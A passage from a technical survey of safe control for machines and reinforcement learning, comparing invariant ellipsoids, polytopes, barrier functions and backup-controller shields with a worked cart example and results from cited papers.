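which is linear in Q and Y. The solver finds these two, and the engineer recovers the controller as K = YQ⁻¹. Nothing is lost, since each pair (P, K) corresponds to exactly one pair (Q, Y). For a controller that acts in steps, with s → As + Bu, the same substitution turns (A + BK)ᵀP(A + BK) ⪯ P into

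[[Q, (AQ + BY)ᵀ], [AQ + BY, Q]] ⪰ 0,

where the inner brackets list the rows of a block matrix.

The ellipsoid must also lie inside the constraint set. Suppose one face of that set is fᵀs ≤ c, with c positive. Every state in the ellipsoid has the form Q^½w for some vector w of length at most 1, and fᵀQ^½w is largest when w points along Q^½f. The maximum is √(fᵀQf), so the condition is

fᵀQf ≤ c²,

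one linear inequality in Q for each face.

The input limit |Ks| ≤ 1 works the same way, with K in place of fᵀ. It becomes KQKᵀ ≤ 1, or YQ⁻¹Yᵀ ≤ 1 in the new variables. The inverse is awkward, but a standard identity, the Schur complement, makes the condition equivalent to

[[1, Y], [Yᵀ, Q]] ⪰ 0,

which is again linear in Q and Y.

The volume of the ellipsoid is proportional to √(det Q), and log det Q is concave. Maximising log det Q under these inequalities is therefore a single convex program, and its solution gives the largest ellipsoid that any linear controller can keep invariant within the limits.

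### The largest ellipse for the cart

Write Q = [[q₁, q₂], [q₂, q₃]] and Y = (y₁, y₂). The walls require q₁ ≤ 1. Invariance requires

[[2q₂, q₃ + y₁], [q₃ + y₁, 2y₂]] ⪯ 0,

so q₂ and y₂ cannot be positive, and 4q₂y₂ must be at least (q₃ + y₁)². The unit disc with u = −x has Q equal to the identity and Y = (−1, 0), which makes this whole matrix zero. To improve on it, q₂ has to become negative, which tilts the ellipse along the leaf.

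The optimum, rounded, is

Q = [[1, −0.44], [−0.44, 1.73]], with u = −0.865x − 0.66v.

For these numbers, KQKᵀ is 0.999, so the controller uses nearly all of the available acceleration. The ellipse is the set where 1.73x² + 0.88xv + v² ≤ 1.54. Its area is π√1.536 = 3.89, or 73% of the leaf.

The ellipse, described by three numbers and used with one linear formula for the controller, therefore matches the coverage of the polygon with six faces, which is 71%. At x = 0 and v = 0.7, where the cart had to brake to stay in the parallelogram, any acceleration between −1 and 1 keeps it in the ellipse for a step of 0.1. The state x = 0.4, v = 1 is just outside the ellipse, as it was for the polygon with four sloping faces per side.

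The ellipse also excludes some safe states, such as a cart parked within 0.06 of a wall. Its top speed is 1.32, compared with 2 for the leaf. Near (0.58, 0.76) on its boundary, the cart must brake fully to stay in the ellipse, although it could coast for another 0.18 units of time and still be in the true region. A nonlinear controller would not help at that point because it could not brake any harder.

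### Where one quadratic function is too stiff

A designer can refine a polygon by adding faces, but an ellipse can't be refined this way, so 73% is the most it can reach for the cart. This is the main objection to ellipsoids, and it applies whenever the limits matter. Legat and Jungers point out that ellipsoids are not restrictive for a linear system without limits, because an invariant ellipsoid exists whenever some controller can keep the state bounded. With limits, the largest invariant region is generally not an ellipsoid, and a linear controller may be unable to keep the state inside it.

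Uncertain and switched systems are harder because a single quadratic function has to work for every value the matrices A and B can take. Petersen showed in 1985 that some uncertain systems have a stabilising nonlinear controller but no linear one. The substitution Y = KQ assumes a linear controller, so it can fail to find an ellipsoid even when one exists.

Several methods keep most of the convenience of ellipsoids while allowing other shapes. *Piecewise semi-ellipsoidal control invariant sets* (Legat, Raković and Jungers, 2020) divides the state space into cones that meet at the origin and uses a different quadratic function in each. The functions must agree where two cones meet, and a condition on their slopes there keeps the region convex. With a single cone, the region is an ordinary ellipsoid. If every matrix has rank one, each quadratic function is the square of a linear one, so the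 boundary is flat within each cone and the region is a polyhedron. A region can also be flat along a wall and curved elsewhere.

The substitution Y = KQ fails for these regions. The program needs to know which cone the next state falls into, which depends on K, and K has disappeared into Y. Legat and colleagues avoid the controller altogether by working with the support function h(z), the largest value of zᵀs over the region, which measures how far the region reaches in direction z. An input can move the next state only along the columns of B. If the inputs are unlimited, a closed convex region is therefore control-invariant in discrete time exactly when

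h(Aᵀz) ≤ h(z) for every z with Bᵀz = 0.

Neither u nor K appears. For an ellipsoid, h(z) = √(zᵀQz), which also shows why the convex program uses Q and not P.

For the cart, the continuous-time version of this condition reduces to q₂ ≤ 0, which means that the cart must not be moving right at the ellipse's rightmost point. There is no other requirement if braking is unlimited. To include the acceleration limit, Legat and Jungers make acceleration a third state variable, whose rate of change is unconstrained.

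For piecewise regions, the condition requires a quadratic function to keep its sign on a cone. Checking this exactly is hard in general, but a linear matrix inequality gives a sufficient test. With m cones, the program has at most m² such inequalities. In the two-dimensional example of Legat and colleagues, even the coarser of two partitions gave a region containing both the ellipse of largest area and the ellipse with the largest sum of squared axes. They plot the gain but give no percentage.

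### Numbers from a cart with a speed limit

Legat and Jungers give numbers for the cart, with the added limit |v| ≤ 1. They also try regions whose support function is a root of a polynomial. Degree 2 gives ellipsoids, and higher degrees give more flexible convex shapes. They check invariance with a sum-of-squares program, which proves that a polynomial is non-negative by writing it as a sum of squares.

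Their score is the largest factor γ by which they can scale a fixed test shape and still fit it inside the region. The test shape's corners lie on the boundary of the maximal set, which therefore scores 1. *Geometric control of hybrid systems* (Legat and Jungers, 2021) repeats the exercise for a cart that can also jump at moments the controller does not choose. A jump flips the sign of the cart's position, and the controller can adjust the result only slightly.

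| Region | γ, cart with speed limit | γ, cart with jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid | 0.81 | 0.894 |
| Polynomial, degree 4 | 0.91 | 0.896 |
| Polynomial, degree 6 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Polynomial, degree 8 | – | 0.96 |
| Polynomial, degree 10 | 0.96 | – |
| Polynomial, degree 20 | 0.98 | – |
| Piecewise, 8 cones | 0.89 | 0.894 |
| Piecewise, 32 cones | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Piecewise, 96 cones | – | 0.94 |

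The two columns use different test shapes, so their scores are not comparable. Within each column, the ellipsoid has the lowest score or ties for it. Raising the degree from 2 to 4 gains 0.10 on the plain cart and almost nothing on the jumping one. Raising the degree also loses the small number of coefficients that made ellipsoids attractive. With acceleration as a third variable, a polynomial of degree 2 has 6 coefficients and one of degree 20 has 231. γ measures how far the region reaches in a few directions, not its area, so a score of 0.98 does not mean that the region covers 98% of the safe states.

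### Several ellipsoids and their convex hull

Another option is to combine several ellipsoids. By the averaging argument for linear systems with convex limits, the convex hull of several control-invariant ellipsoids is also control-invariant. For the cart, the unit disc, which u = −x keeps invariant, covers 59% of the leaf. The ellipse 2x² + 2xv + v² ≤ 1, which u = −x − v keeps invariant, also covers 59%. The two regions cover different parts of the leaf, and their convex hull has area 2 + 2 arctan 2 ≈ 4.21, or 79% of the leaf. Adding the 73% ellipse increases the hull's coverage to 82%, close to the 84% covered by the ten-sided polygon.

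*Risk-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Control of Stochastic Linear Systems* (Esmaeili, Niknejad and Modares, 2025) relaxes this further by not requiring any ellipsoid to be invariant alone. It arranges the ellipsoids in a cycle and gives each its own linear controller, which only has to move the state from that ellipsoid into a neighbouring one. Inside the hull, the safe controller averages the inputs from these linear controllers, as the proof of the vertex control theorem averages corner inputs. The paper reports that when each ellipsoid had to be invariant by itself, the program tended to return the same ellipsoid several times.

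Their method designs the safe controller from recorded data, without an explicit model of the system. It is "risk-aware" because the controller is meant to keep the variance of the next state small. While the learned policy runs, a filter mixes in just enough of the safe controller's action to keep the predicted next state in the hull, with a margin for noise.

In their two-dimensional example the constraint set has six faces. An earlier method, which looks for one linear controller that makes the whole set invariant, had no solution. The hull of three ellipsoids, in the version that assumes a known model, almost filled the set, though they give no percentage. They then ran 100 simulations with random noise:

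| Controller | Runs that stayed in the constraint set | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Learned optimal policy alone | 0 of 100 | 136,270 |
| Safe controller alone | 100 of 100 | 137,360 |
| Policy mixed with safe controller | 100 of 100 | 136,520 |

The mixture's cost is only 0.2% higher than the unsafe policy's. This is a good result for the filter, but it is weak evidence about the region's shape, because the policy that failed every run had no safety mechanism. In a more relevant comparison, Esmaeili and colleagues gave a rival design the same mixing rule and a single ellipsoid, and it violated the constraints where theirs did not. But the rival also ignored the variance of the noise, so the experiment does not show whether the violations came from that or from the single ellipsoid.

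The guarantee is also weaker than that of an ordinary safe region, which holds at every step by induction. It limits the chance of leaving the hull in one step to a chosen level, here 10%. By itself, a 90% chance of staying inside at each step gives only a 35% chance of staying inside for ten steps. Results in simulation were far better. But no bounded region could contain a system with Gaussian noise with certainty, because the noise has no maximum size.

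### A small core around an equilibrium

In many designs, an ellipsoid certifies only a small neighbourhood of an equilibrium, a state where the machine can rest, and another method covers the rest of the safe region. Ellipsoids suit this purpose because a linear model is most accurate close to an equilibrium.

The cart can show why. Suppose the track is slightly uneven and adds an acceleration of x², which the linear model leaves out. Under u = −x − v, the function 1.5x² + xv + v² now changes at rate

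−(x² + v²) + (x + 2v)x².

At distance r from the origin, the first part is −r² and the second is at most √5 r³, so their sum is negative and the function still falls wherever r is below 1/√5, or about 0.45. The largest ellipse of this family inside the circle of that radius has area 0.39, compared with 2.34 on the level track. The region is small, but it is a valid certificate for a nonlinear system and took only two lines to calculate.

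*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a certified core of this kind. Its fallback is a linear controller with a safe envelope computed by a semidefinite program. At every step, the machine receives a weighted average of the learned action and the fallback's action, with more weight on the fallback as the safety margin shrinks. Cao, Zhao and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on a physical cart-pole.

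A planner can also chain small ellipsoids together. *SAFE--MA--RRT* (2025), a motion planner for several vehicles, computes an ellipsoid within a polytope of allowed states, and a matching controller, at each sampled waypoint. It builds a path from ellipsoids that overlap. Although each ellipsoid is convex, the chain can bend around an obstacle. Simulating a backup controller can also extend the safe region from an ellipsoid to all the states from which the controller returns the machine to it.

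Predictive control uses ellipsoids as sets that a short plan must stay inside. In *Computing controlled invariant sets for hybrid systems with applications to model-predictive control*, Legat, Tabuada and Jungers (2018) simulated a truck with a trailer that must obey a new speed limit within 0.8 seconds of receiving it. An ordinary planner with a horizon of up to 9.2 seconds reached a point where no permitted acceleration satisfied the constraints. A horizon of three steps, or 1.2 seconds, was enough when the state was confined to precomputed ellipsoids.

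## Barrier functions: regions defined by the sign of a function

A barrier function h assigns a number to every state, and the safe region is the set of states where h(s) ≥ 0. Ellipsoids and polytopes can also be written this way. For the ellipsoid sᵀPs ≤ 1, h(s) = 1 − sᵀPs, and for the polytope Fs ≤ y, h(s) is the smallest entry of y − Fs.

But h can also be any other function, which is the main advantage of barrier functions. If a robot at position q has to avoid a round pillar with centre p and radius r, the function h(q) = |q − p| − r describes all the free space around it. This region is curved and non-convex, so a single polytope or ellipsoid could cover only part of it. The theory doesn't assume linear dynamics either. Whatever the shape of the region, a filter only has to check one inequality on the current input.

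### The barrier condition and its decay term

Suppose the state changes at rate f(s) + g(s)u. The functions f and g may be nonlinear, but the input enters linearly, as it does in most models of robots and vehicles. By the chain rule, h changes at rate ∇h(s)·(f(s) + g(s)u), where ∇h is the gradient of h. The function is a valid barrier function if every state in the region has an admissible input u with

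∇h(s)·(f(s) + g(s)u) ≥ −α(h(s)).

Here α is a continuous, increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = ch with a positive constant c.

On the boundary, h = 0 and the right-hand side is zero, so h cannot fall, which is Nagumo's condition again. In the interior, h may fall, but only at a limited rate. With α(h) = ch, the condition makes the sum of ch and the rate of change of h non-negative. The rate of change of eᶜᵗh is eᶜᵗ times this sum, so eᶜᵗh never decreases. Therefore h(t) is at least e⁻ᶜᵗh(0) and never turns negative. *Navigating Polytopes with Safety* (Molnar, 2025) states the theorem for general α, provided the controller's output varies continuously with the state.

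For a controller that acts in steps, the condition is

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) h(s), with η between 0 and 1.

With η = 1, the next state only has to be in the region, so the permitted inputs are exactly the safe action set. With η = 0, h cannot decrease, so the machine can never move closer to the boundary. Values in between let the machine approach the boundary gradually. After n steps, h is at least (1 − η)ⁿ times its initial value.

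The decay term therefore controls how fast the machine may approach the boundary without changing the region itself. It also helps if a disturbance pushes the state out of the region, where h is negative and −α(h) is positive, so an input that satisfies the condition makes h rise again. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with Multiple Control Inputs* (2022) mentions this robustness as a reason to define α for negative values too.

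### The smallest correction to an action

At any given moment the state is fixed, so the condition is a linear inequality in u. Write a = g(s)ᵀ∇h(s) for the influence of the input on h, and b = −α(h(s)) − ∇h(s)·f(s) for everything else. The condition becomes a·u ≥ b. If the policy proposes the action w, a safety filter looks for the nearest action that satisfies it:

minimise |u − w|² subject to a·u ≥ b.

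This is a quadratic program, a convex problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. With a single constraint it has a solution on paper. If a·w ≥ b, the filter leaves the action alone. Otherwise the nearest permitted action lies on the plane a·u = b, and the shortest way there is along a. Substituting u = w + ta into a·u = b gives t = (b − a·w)/|a|², so the filter applies

u = w + (b − a·w) a / |a|².

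The formula takes only a few multiplications, whatever the shape of the region. Limits on the inputs, or several barriers at once, add more linear constraints and usually require a solver. The formula fails if a = 0, because the input then does not immediately affect h.

The program is generally harder to solve in discrete time, because h(next state) can be nonlinear in u even when the dynamics are linear in u.

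### The cart's braking distance as a barrier

For the cart, a good barrier function is the room that would be left in front of each wall after a full stop:

- right wall: h = 1 − x − v²/2 if v ≥ 0, and 1 − x otherwise
- left wall: h = 1 + x − v²/2 if v ≤ 0, and 1 + x otherwise

Both are non-negative exactly on the leaf, so together they certify 100% of the true safe region.

To check the barrier condition, take a cart moving right. The room at the left wall grows, so only the right wall matters, and its h changes at rate −v(1 + u). With α(h) = ch the condition is

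u ≤ −1 + ch/v.

Full braking always satisfies the condition. If a policy proposes u = 0.7 at x = 0.4 and v = 1, where h = 0.1, the filter changes it to 0 for c = 10, −0.5 for c = 5 and −0.9 for c = 1. All three filters certify the same leaf, but those with a smaller c brake earlier. If the controller holds each input for 0.1 units of time, c = 10 gives the same limit on u as the safe action set found earlier for this state, and a larger c would let the cart leave the leaf.

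### When the input acts through acceleration

This function came from a braking calculation of a kind that is rarely available. The constraint itself, h₀ = 1 − x, does not work as the barrier because it changes at rate −v, which does not contain u. The acceleration therefore cannot immediately change whether the condition −v ≥ −α(1 − x) holds.

The usual remedy is a higher-order barrier function. It takes the condition that the input cannot enforce directly and makes it a constraint of its own:

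h₁ = −v + α₁(1 − x) ≥ 0.

In words, the cart must go slower the closer it is to the wall. The rate of h₁ contains u, so a filter can impose the ordinary barrier condition on h₁. As long as h₁ stays non-negative, h₀ satisfies its own condition and also stays non-negative. The certified region is the set where both functions are non-negative. *High-order Barrier Functions* (2021) proves the same result for constructions with any number of stages.

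The simplest α₁ is linear with gain k, which gives h₁ = k(1 − x) − v. The time derivative of h₁ is −u − kv. This must not be negative on the face h₁ = 0, so u ≤ −kv there. The face is the line x + v/k = 1. By the earlier polygon calculation, full braking keeps the cart from crossing this line only if 1/k ≥ √2, or k ≤ 1/√2.

With the largest permitted gain and the mirrored constraint for the left wall, the region is

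|x| ≤ 1 and |x + √2v| ≤ 1.

This region is the earlier parallelogram, which covers 53% of the leaf. The controller u = −v/√2, which kept the cart inside that parallelogram, also satisfies the conditions for both walls.

The higher-order construction can recover the other 47%, and so the whole leaf, with α₁(r) = √(2r). The constraint h₁ ≥ 0 then becomes v ≤ √(2(1 − x)), which for a cart moving right is the same as x + v²/2 ≤ 1. However, the square root has infinite slope at the wall, which breaks the smoothness assumptions of the standard theorem.

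A square root is not always the better choice. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (2019) compares square-root, linear and quadratic functions in a vehicle example. The square-root version restricted the input from the start, when the barrier's value was still 90. The quadratic version restricted it last, but then tended to need larger inputs.

Combining the two walls into one smooth function, 1 − x², causes a different problem. The function's slope is zero at x = 0, so h₁ falls there at rate 2v² whatever the acceleration. At high enough speed, this exceeds any fixed limit on the decay. *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (2025) discusses this example and multiplies the decay term by a factor that grows with v², which restores a solution if acceleration is unlimited.

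*A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) shows that no other function of position would do better in the standard construction, because a smooth function that is positive between the walls and zero at both must have zero slope somewhere in between. Using one function per wall avoids this problem and a worse one, that the combined region contains every speed at x = 0, including v = 1.5, from which the cart cannot stop in time.

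So the same cart and acceleration limit give 53% when h comes from a linear gain, 73% when it comes from the best ellipse, and 100% when it comes from the braking distance. All three are barrier functions covered by the same theorem. When engineers report that barrier functions are or are not conservative, their finding applies to the particular h they used.

### When the program has no solution

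Many definitions of a barrier function, including Molnar's, let the input take any value. Real actuators have limits, and the quadratic program may have no solution once those limits are added.

Suppose the engineer picks the gain k = 2 for the cart, perhaps because a higher gain lets it drive closer to the wall at speed. The cart starts at rest at the left wall, and the policy applies full acceleration. If the filter intervenes only at the face v = 2(1 − x), it does so at x = 0.22 and v = 1.56. The program then requires u ≤ −3.12, but the brakes can only deliver −1. Even with full braking, the cart hits the wall at a speed of 0.94. Without the acceleration limit, the same filter would be sound.

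*Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) treats the input limit as another barrier. The program chooses an auxiliary input that determines how the real input changes, so it can account for the limit before the actuator saturates. In a simulation with accelerations as inputs, a robot passed two obstacles and stayed within its limits. But the method cannot make a region control-invariant if the machine is too weak to stay in it, so the engineer still has to find a suitable h.

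### Writing the function by hand

If the physics is simple enough, an engineer can write down h directly, as with the braking distance. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, adaptive cruise control, where h comes from the distance to the car in front.

Handwritten barriers are especially common for robots with a separate controller that tracks velocity commands. A simplified model of such a robot assumes it can stop instantly, so there is no braking distance and the free space itself is control-invariant. The remaining problem is geometric, and barrier functions combine well with polytopes and ellipsoids for this purpose.

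Molnar builds a barrier for a robot and obstacles with flat faces. Each face gives a linear function that is positive on its safe side. Taking the minimum of several such functions gives the intersection of their regions, and taking the maximum gives the union. The free space around an L-shaped obstacle, for example, is a union of convex pieces, so its function is a maximum of minimums. Since this has kinks, Molnar replaces the minimum by the smooth formula

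−(1/κ) ln(e^(−κh₁) + e^(−κh₂) + …),

which is always slightly smaller than the true minimum and approaches it as κ grows. A similar formula for the maximum is slightly too large, so he subtracts a small buffer.

Molnar also accounts for the robot's shape, by requiring all its corners to lie in the same convex piece of free space. This excludes some harmless positions near the corners of obstacles but gives a single explicit formula. In one simulation, an elliptical robot passes an elliptical obstacle. Each is approximated by a polygon with 32 corners, so the formula combines 1,024 linear functions. In another, a hexagonal robot passes through a revolving door. If the door had been standing still, the robot would have stopped in front of it permanently, because a barrier filter does not plan a way around.

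All of Molnar's examples command velocity directly. For machines that command forces, he gives an extension,

H = h(q) − |v − k(q)|²/(2μ),

where k(q) is a safe velocity for the simplified model and μ is a positive constant. It certifies a state only if the actual velocity is close enough to the safe one, so it again gives up some safe states.

*Collision-free Control Barrier Functions for General Ellipsoids via Separating Hyperplane* (Wu and Liu, 2025) avoids computing the distance between two ellipsoids. Two convex bodies do not overlap if a plane separates them. An ellipsoid lies on one side of a plane exactly when the distance from its centre to the plane is at least its reach perpendicular to the plane, which is given by the support function from the previous section. This condition gives one barrier function per body. The plane's direction and offset become extra variables, and the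 quadratic program moves the plane along with the bodies.

They prove that the program always has a solution by showing that all the bodies and planes can stand still. Both barrier functions then stay constant, which the condition allows because −α(h) is never positive inside the region. The proof still holds with speed limits, but not with acceleration inputs, because a moving body then can't stop at once.

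Ten ellipsoids in the plane form 45 pairs, and the program has 165 variables. On a laptop, a step took 11.8 milliseconds on average. Two earlier barrier methods, which first solve a separate optimisation problem for each pair, took 14.1 and 32.2 milliseconds. Wu and Liu also tested the method on two small wheeled robots, which did not collide.

 Both reached their targets without a collision.

### Searching with sums of squares

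If the dynamics are polynomial, a sum-of-squares program can search for h. This is a semidefinite program, like the search for an ellipsoid. To prove that a polynomial p is nonnegative on the safe region, where h ≥ 0, it is enough to find a sum of squares σ such that p − σh is also a sum of squares, because then p ≥ σh ≥ 0 throughout that region.

For the cart, the engineer looks for polynomials h and u, a polynomial λ, and sums of squares σ₁ and σ₂, such that these three expressions are sums of squares:

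- (rate of h) + λh, so that h cannot fall where it is zero
- 1 − u² − σ₁h, so that the input respects its limit throughout the region
- 1 − x² − σ₂h, so that the region lies between the walls

One solution is h = 1 − 2x² − 2xv − v² with u = −x − v, λ = 0 and σ₁ = σ₂ = 1. The three expressions are then 2x², x² and (x + v)², which anyone can check by multiplying out the brackets. The solution certifies one of the earlier ellipses, which covers 59% of the leaf. Higher-degree polynomials can follow the leaf more closely.

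The problem is not convex when h, λ, σ₁, σ₂ and u are all unknown, because h multiplies λ, σ₁ and σ₂, and its gradient multiplies u. A common approach is to fix h and solve for the rest, then fix some of those and improve h, and repeat. Each step is convex, but the final region depends on the starting point. The search can also miss a valid barrier, because some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares. The programs grow quickly with the number of state variables.

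### Training a neural network

A neural network can represent h when the dynamics are too complicated for either approach. It can be trained with a penalty at sampled states where the barrier condition fails, or trained to match a function already known to be a barrier.

He and colleagues do the latter. Their target, signed so that positive means safe, is the smallest margin to the constraints that the machine will ever have if it acts as well as possible from now on. The region where this margin is non-negative is the maximal control-invariant set. For the cart in continuous time, the target is the smaller of the two braking-distance functions, so training means learning the braking distance from samples.

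An ordinary barrier filter still needs a model at run time, to predict what an action will do to h. He and colleagues remove this need with a state-action barrier function Q(s, u), which scores the state and the input together. If m(s) is the current margin and s′ the next state, Q satisfies

Q(s, u) = min{m(s), max over u′ of Q(s′, u′)}.

This resembles the equation that reinforcement learning solves for expected reward, with a minimum in place of a sum, so existing algorithms can learn Q from recorded transitions. The filter permits only actions with Q ≥ 0. For the cart at x = 0.4 and v = 1, with steps of 0.1, Q is about −0.08 for u = 0.7, zero for u = 0 and 0.1 for full braking.

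Learning Q this way has no formal guarantee, because the errors can grow without bound. He and colleagues therefore offer a second method, which learns from an existing safe controller. If the learned functions satisfy the required inequalities up to an error ε, tightening the constraints by 2ε/(1 − β) restores the guarantee, where β is a design parameter below 1. In their vehicle example, ε was 0.083 and β was 0.1, so the required margin was about 0.18, and they used 0.2. They checked the inequalities only at sampled points, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

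The main comparison simulated a vehicle with four state variables moving among obstacles, starting from 141 random states. The table gives the share of runs without a violation. DDPG is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions, and the potential field is a hand-designed controller that pulls the vehicle towards its goal.

| Policy | No filter | Barrier with a learned model | State-action barrier |
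|---|---|---|---|
| Potential field, ignoring obstacles | 58% | 79% | 100% |
| DDPG, ignoring constraints | 71% | 79% | 96% |
| DDPG, trained with penalties | 82% | 89% | 100% |

The state-action filter is clearly better than the one with a learned model, a difference that He and colleagues attribute to model errors adding to the errors in the barrier. The state-action filter had no violations and took under 3 milliseconds per step. A predictive controller with a horizon of 20 steps also had no violations, but took 33 milliseconds per step.

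But the state-action barrier in this table is the version without a guarantee, which was chosen for its larger region. All 141 starting states were inside the regions that both filters classify as safe, so a valid barrier would have scored 100% in every row. The five failures with DDPG show that the learned function was not quite a valid barrier. Proving that a neural barrier is valid is a separate and demanding task. Collecting the training data also involves violations, so it has to be done in a simulator or somewhere a crash does no harm.

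### Barriers in the training loop

*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) is an early paper combining barrier functions with reinforcement learning. Its goal was to keep the system safe during training, even with a poor model. The controller adds a correction from a quadratic program to each action of the policy. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, learns the difference between the model and the real dynamics, and the quadratic program keeps a margin for that uncertainty.

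They used only barriers of the form h(s) = pᵀs + q. Such a function is linear apart from the constant q, so the discrete-time condition is linear in the input and the program stays quadratic. This form also makes their safe regions polytopes, so this well-known barrier method is polyhedral in the terms of this comparison.

To make sure that the program has a solution under actuator limits, Cheng and colleagues allow it to miss the barrier condition by an amount ε, at a very high cost. The condition becomes h(next state) ≥ (1 − η)h(s) − ε. Adding ε/η to both sides gives

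h(next state) + ε/η ≥ (1 − η)(h(s) + ε/η),

which is the ordinary condition for a region that is larger by ε/η. If ε never exceeds some bound anywhere in the larger region, the state stays in that region. This is useful when the bound is small, but the larger region may extend past the original limit.

They tested the method on a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 1 radian of upright, using a model whose mass and length were 40% too large. In a second test, they controlled the fourth of five cars in a line. With the barriers, no run left the safe set in either task. Without them, the pendulum left it by a wide margin during training, and almost all of the car runs had collisions. However, the method needs someone to supply a valid safe set, which Cheng and colleagues call a significant assumption. Like the cart's walls, a limit on the pendulum's angle alone does not define a valid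 safe set, because the available torque can't stop the pendulum in time if it swings fast enough.

Huang, Li and Han (2022), in *Barrier Certified Safety Learning Control*, replaced the quadratic program with a sum-of-squares program, which allows polynomial barriers. They took h as given and searched for a polynomial correction to the action, alternating between two convex steps, one for the multiplier of h and one for the correction. They trained DDPG for 150 episodes on the same pendulum, with a polynomial in place of the sine in its dynamics. The sum-of-squares version stayed within the limit throughout, while the quadratic-program version sometimes exceeded it.

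That last result conflicts with the result of Cheng and colleagues, who saw no violations with the quadratic program on this task. Huang and colleagues also require that h never falls, which is the strictest setting of the decay term. Their better safety record may come from this requirement rather than from the polynomial barriers. They note that their method takes more computing time, but give no figures.

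Both methods keep the filter running after training. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses it only during training, so that the finished policy can run without it. The simulator applies the closed-form correction to every action, and the reward penalizes proposed actions that break the barrier condition or differ from the corrected ones.

The closed-form correction comes from the continuous-time condition, but a simulator moves in steps. Yang and colleagues bound the difference for a robot whose velocity is the input. With steps of length τ and α(h) = ch,

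h after n steps ≥ (1 − cτ)ⁿ h(0) − μ/(cτ),

where μ is the largest error from treating h as linear over one step. As the steps get shorter, μ shrinks faster than τ, so the last term vanishes. For any fixed step length, however, h can become slightly negative.

They trained policies to cross a plane with obstacles and tested each in 1,000 random environments. The table gives the share of runs that reached the goal.

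| Training | With filter at run time | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

A policy trained with only the filter does worse when the filter is removed than a policy trained without one, because it has learned to rely on the corrections. The penalty accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Without a filter at run time, the combined method is only 0.8 percentage points ahead of the penalty alone, which is within the sampling error for 1,000 runs. With random disturbances added to the dynamics, the gap grows to 4.1 points (91.7% against 87.6%). The filter also prevented violations during training.

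Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, to avoid obstacles and climb stairs. For the stairs, h is the horizontal distance between the swinging foot and the next riser. The robot climbed steps 0.3 metres high without a filter, but it caught its feet and stumbled when its policy was trained without the barrier terms. These barriers describe only the motion of the foot or base, not the robot's balance or motor limits. With the filter off, nothing enforces even those conditions, so the evidence for the robot's safety is test results, not a certificate.

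## Regions defined by a backup controller instead of a formula

Polytopes, ellipsoids and barrier functions require an engineer to write down the safe region before the machine runs, but a backup policy, a controller kept in reserve, does not. Instead, a computer checks whether a state is safe by simulating the backup policy from that state. The state belongs to the safe region if the simulated machine reaches a small certified region, called the base set, within a fixed time without breaking the constraints.

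The main argument for this approach is that the computer only has to check the states the machine meets. Computing an explicit region requires covering all states in advance, and the work can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, adds that unfamiliar surroundings make this worse, because the positions of the obstacles become part of the state. Simulating the backup controller requires only the current positions of the obstacles.

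For the cart, the obvious backup policy is to brake fully until the cart stops and then apply u = 0. The base set consists of the states at rest between the walls. Stopping from speed v takes time v, so a simulation of length T certifies exactly those states in the leaf whose speed is at most T, and the engineer doesn't need the formula for the leaf to run it. The certified states make up 69% of the leaf with T = 1 and all of it with T = 2.

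But the result depends on the backup policy. If the policy uses only half of the available braking, the stopping distance doubles to v², and the region covers 71% of the leaf no matter how long the simulation runs.

### Why the region is control-invariant

Suppose the backup policy takes the machine from a state s through s₁, s₂ and so on, and reaches the base set at s_N. The first action takes the machine to s₁. A new simulation from s₁ passes through s₂, …, s_N and then takes one more step, which also ends in the base set because the backup policy never leaves that set once it is there. The state s₁ therefore passes the same test as s, so the backup policy's action is safe at every state in the region.

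The proof does not require the backup policy to be good outside the base set. A poor policy makes the region small, but the region is still control-invariant because it contains only the states from which that policy succeeds.

In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Rabiee and Safari (2023) use a region defined by backup policies to avoid safety violations while training a new backup policy. They start with several hand-designed backup policies, each with its own base set, and add a neural network as another. A state is in the region if at least one of the policies can recover from it. At first the network can recover from few states, so the hand-designed policies account for most of the region. The region grows as the network improves.

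### Model predictive shielding

Bastani's method, model predictive shielding, turns the test into a yes-or-no decision. At each step it predicts where the learned policy's action would take the machine and simulates the backup policy from there. If the backup policy succeeds, the machine takes the learned action; otherwise it takes the backup policy's action. Either way, the next state is in the region, so by induction the machine stays there.

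Suppose the cart is at x = 0.4 with v = 1, and the policy proposes u = 0.7. After 0.1 units of time the cart would be at x = 0.504 with v = 1.07, and full braking would stop it at x = 1.076, beyond the wall. The shield rejects the action and brakes fully, although coasting would also have been safe.

Bastani builds the backup policy from two controllers. A recovery policy, which can be trained with reinforcement learning, drives the machine towards an equilibrium, and a linear controller keeps it there. If the equilibrium is unstable, as when a pole is balanced upright, he uses a sum-of-squares program to find an ellipsoid of states that the machine never leaves under the linear controller.

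Bastani tested the shield on a simulated cart-pole that had to move right while keeping the pole within 0.15 radians of upright. The policies trained on runs of 200 steps, and at that length the learned policy was safe even without the shield and travelled further than with it. When Bastani extended the runs to 1,000 steps, almost none of the states the unshielded policy visited were safe, while the shielded policy never broke the limit. With only the linear controller as the shield's backup, the cart also stayed safe but barely moved, because the shield's region was just the base set. The ellipsoid came from a polynomial approximation of the dynamics, so the formal guarantee does not strictly cover this test.

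### Backup barrier functions

A backup barrier function allows smaller corrections. Its value h(s) is the smallest safety margin along the simulated backup trajectory, including the margin by which the trajectory ends inside the base set. Under full braking, the cart is closest to the right wall when it stops, at a distance of 1 − x − v²/2. The simulation thus produces the braking-distance barrier from the previous section without anyone having to derive it.

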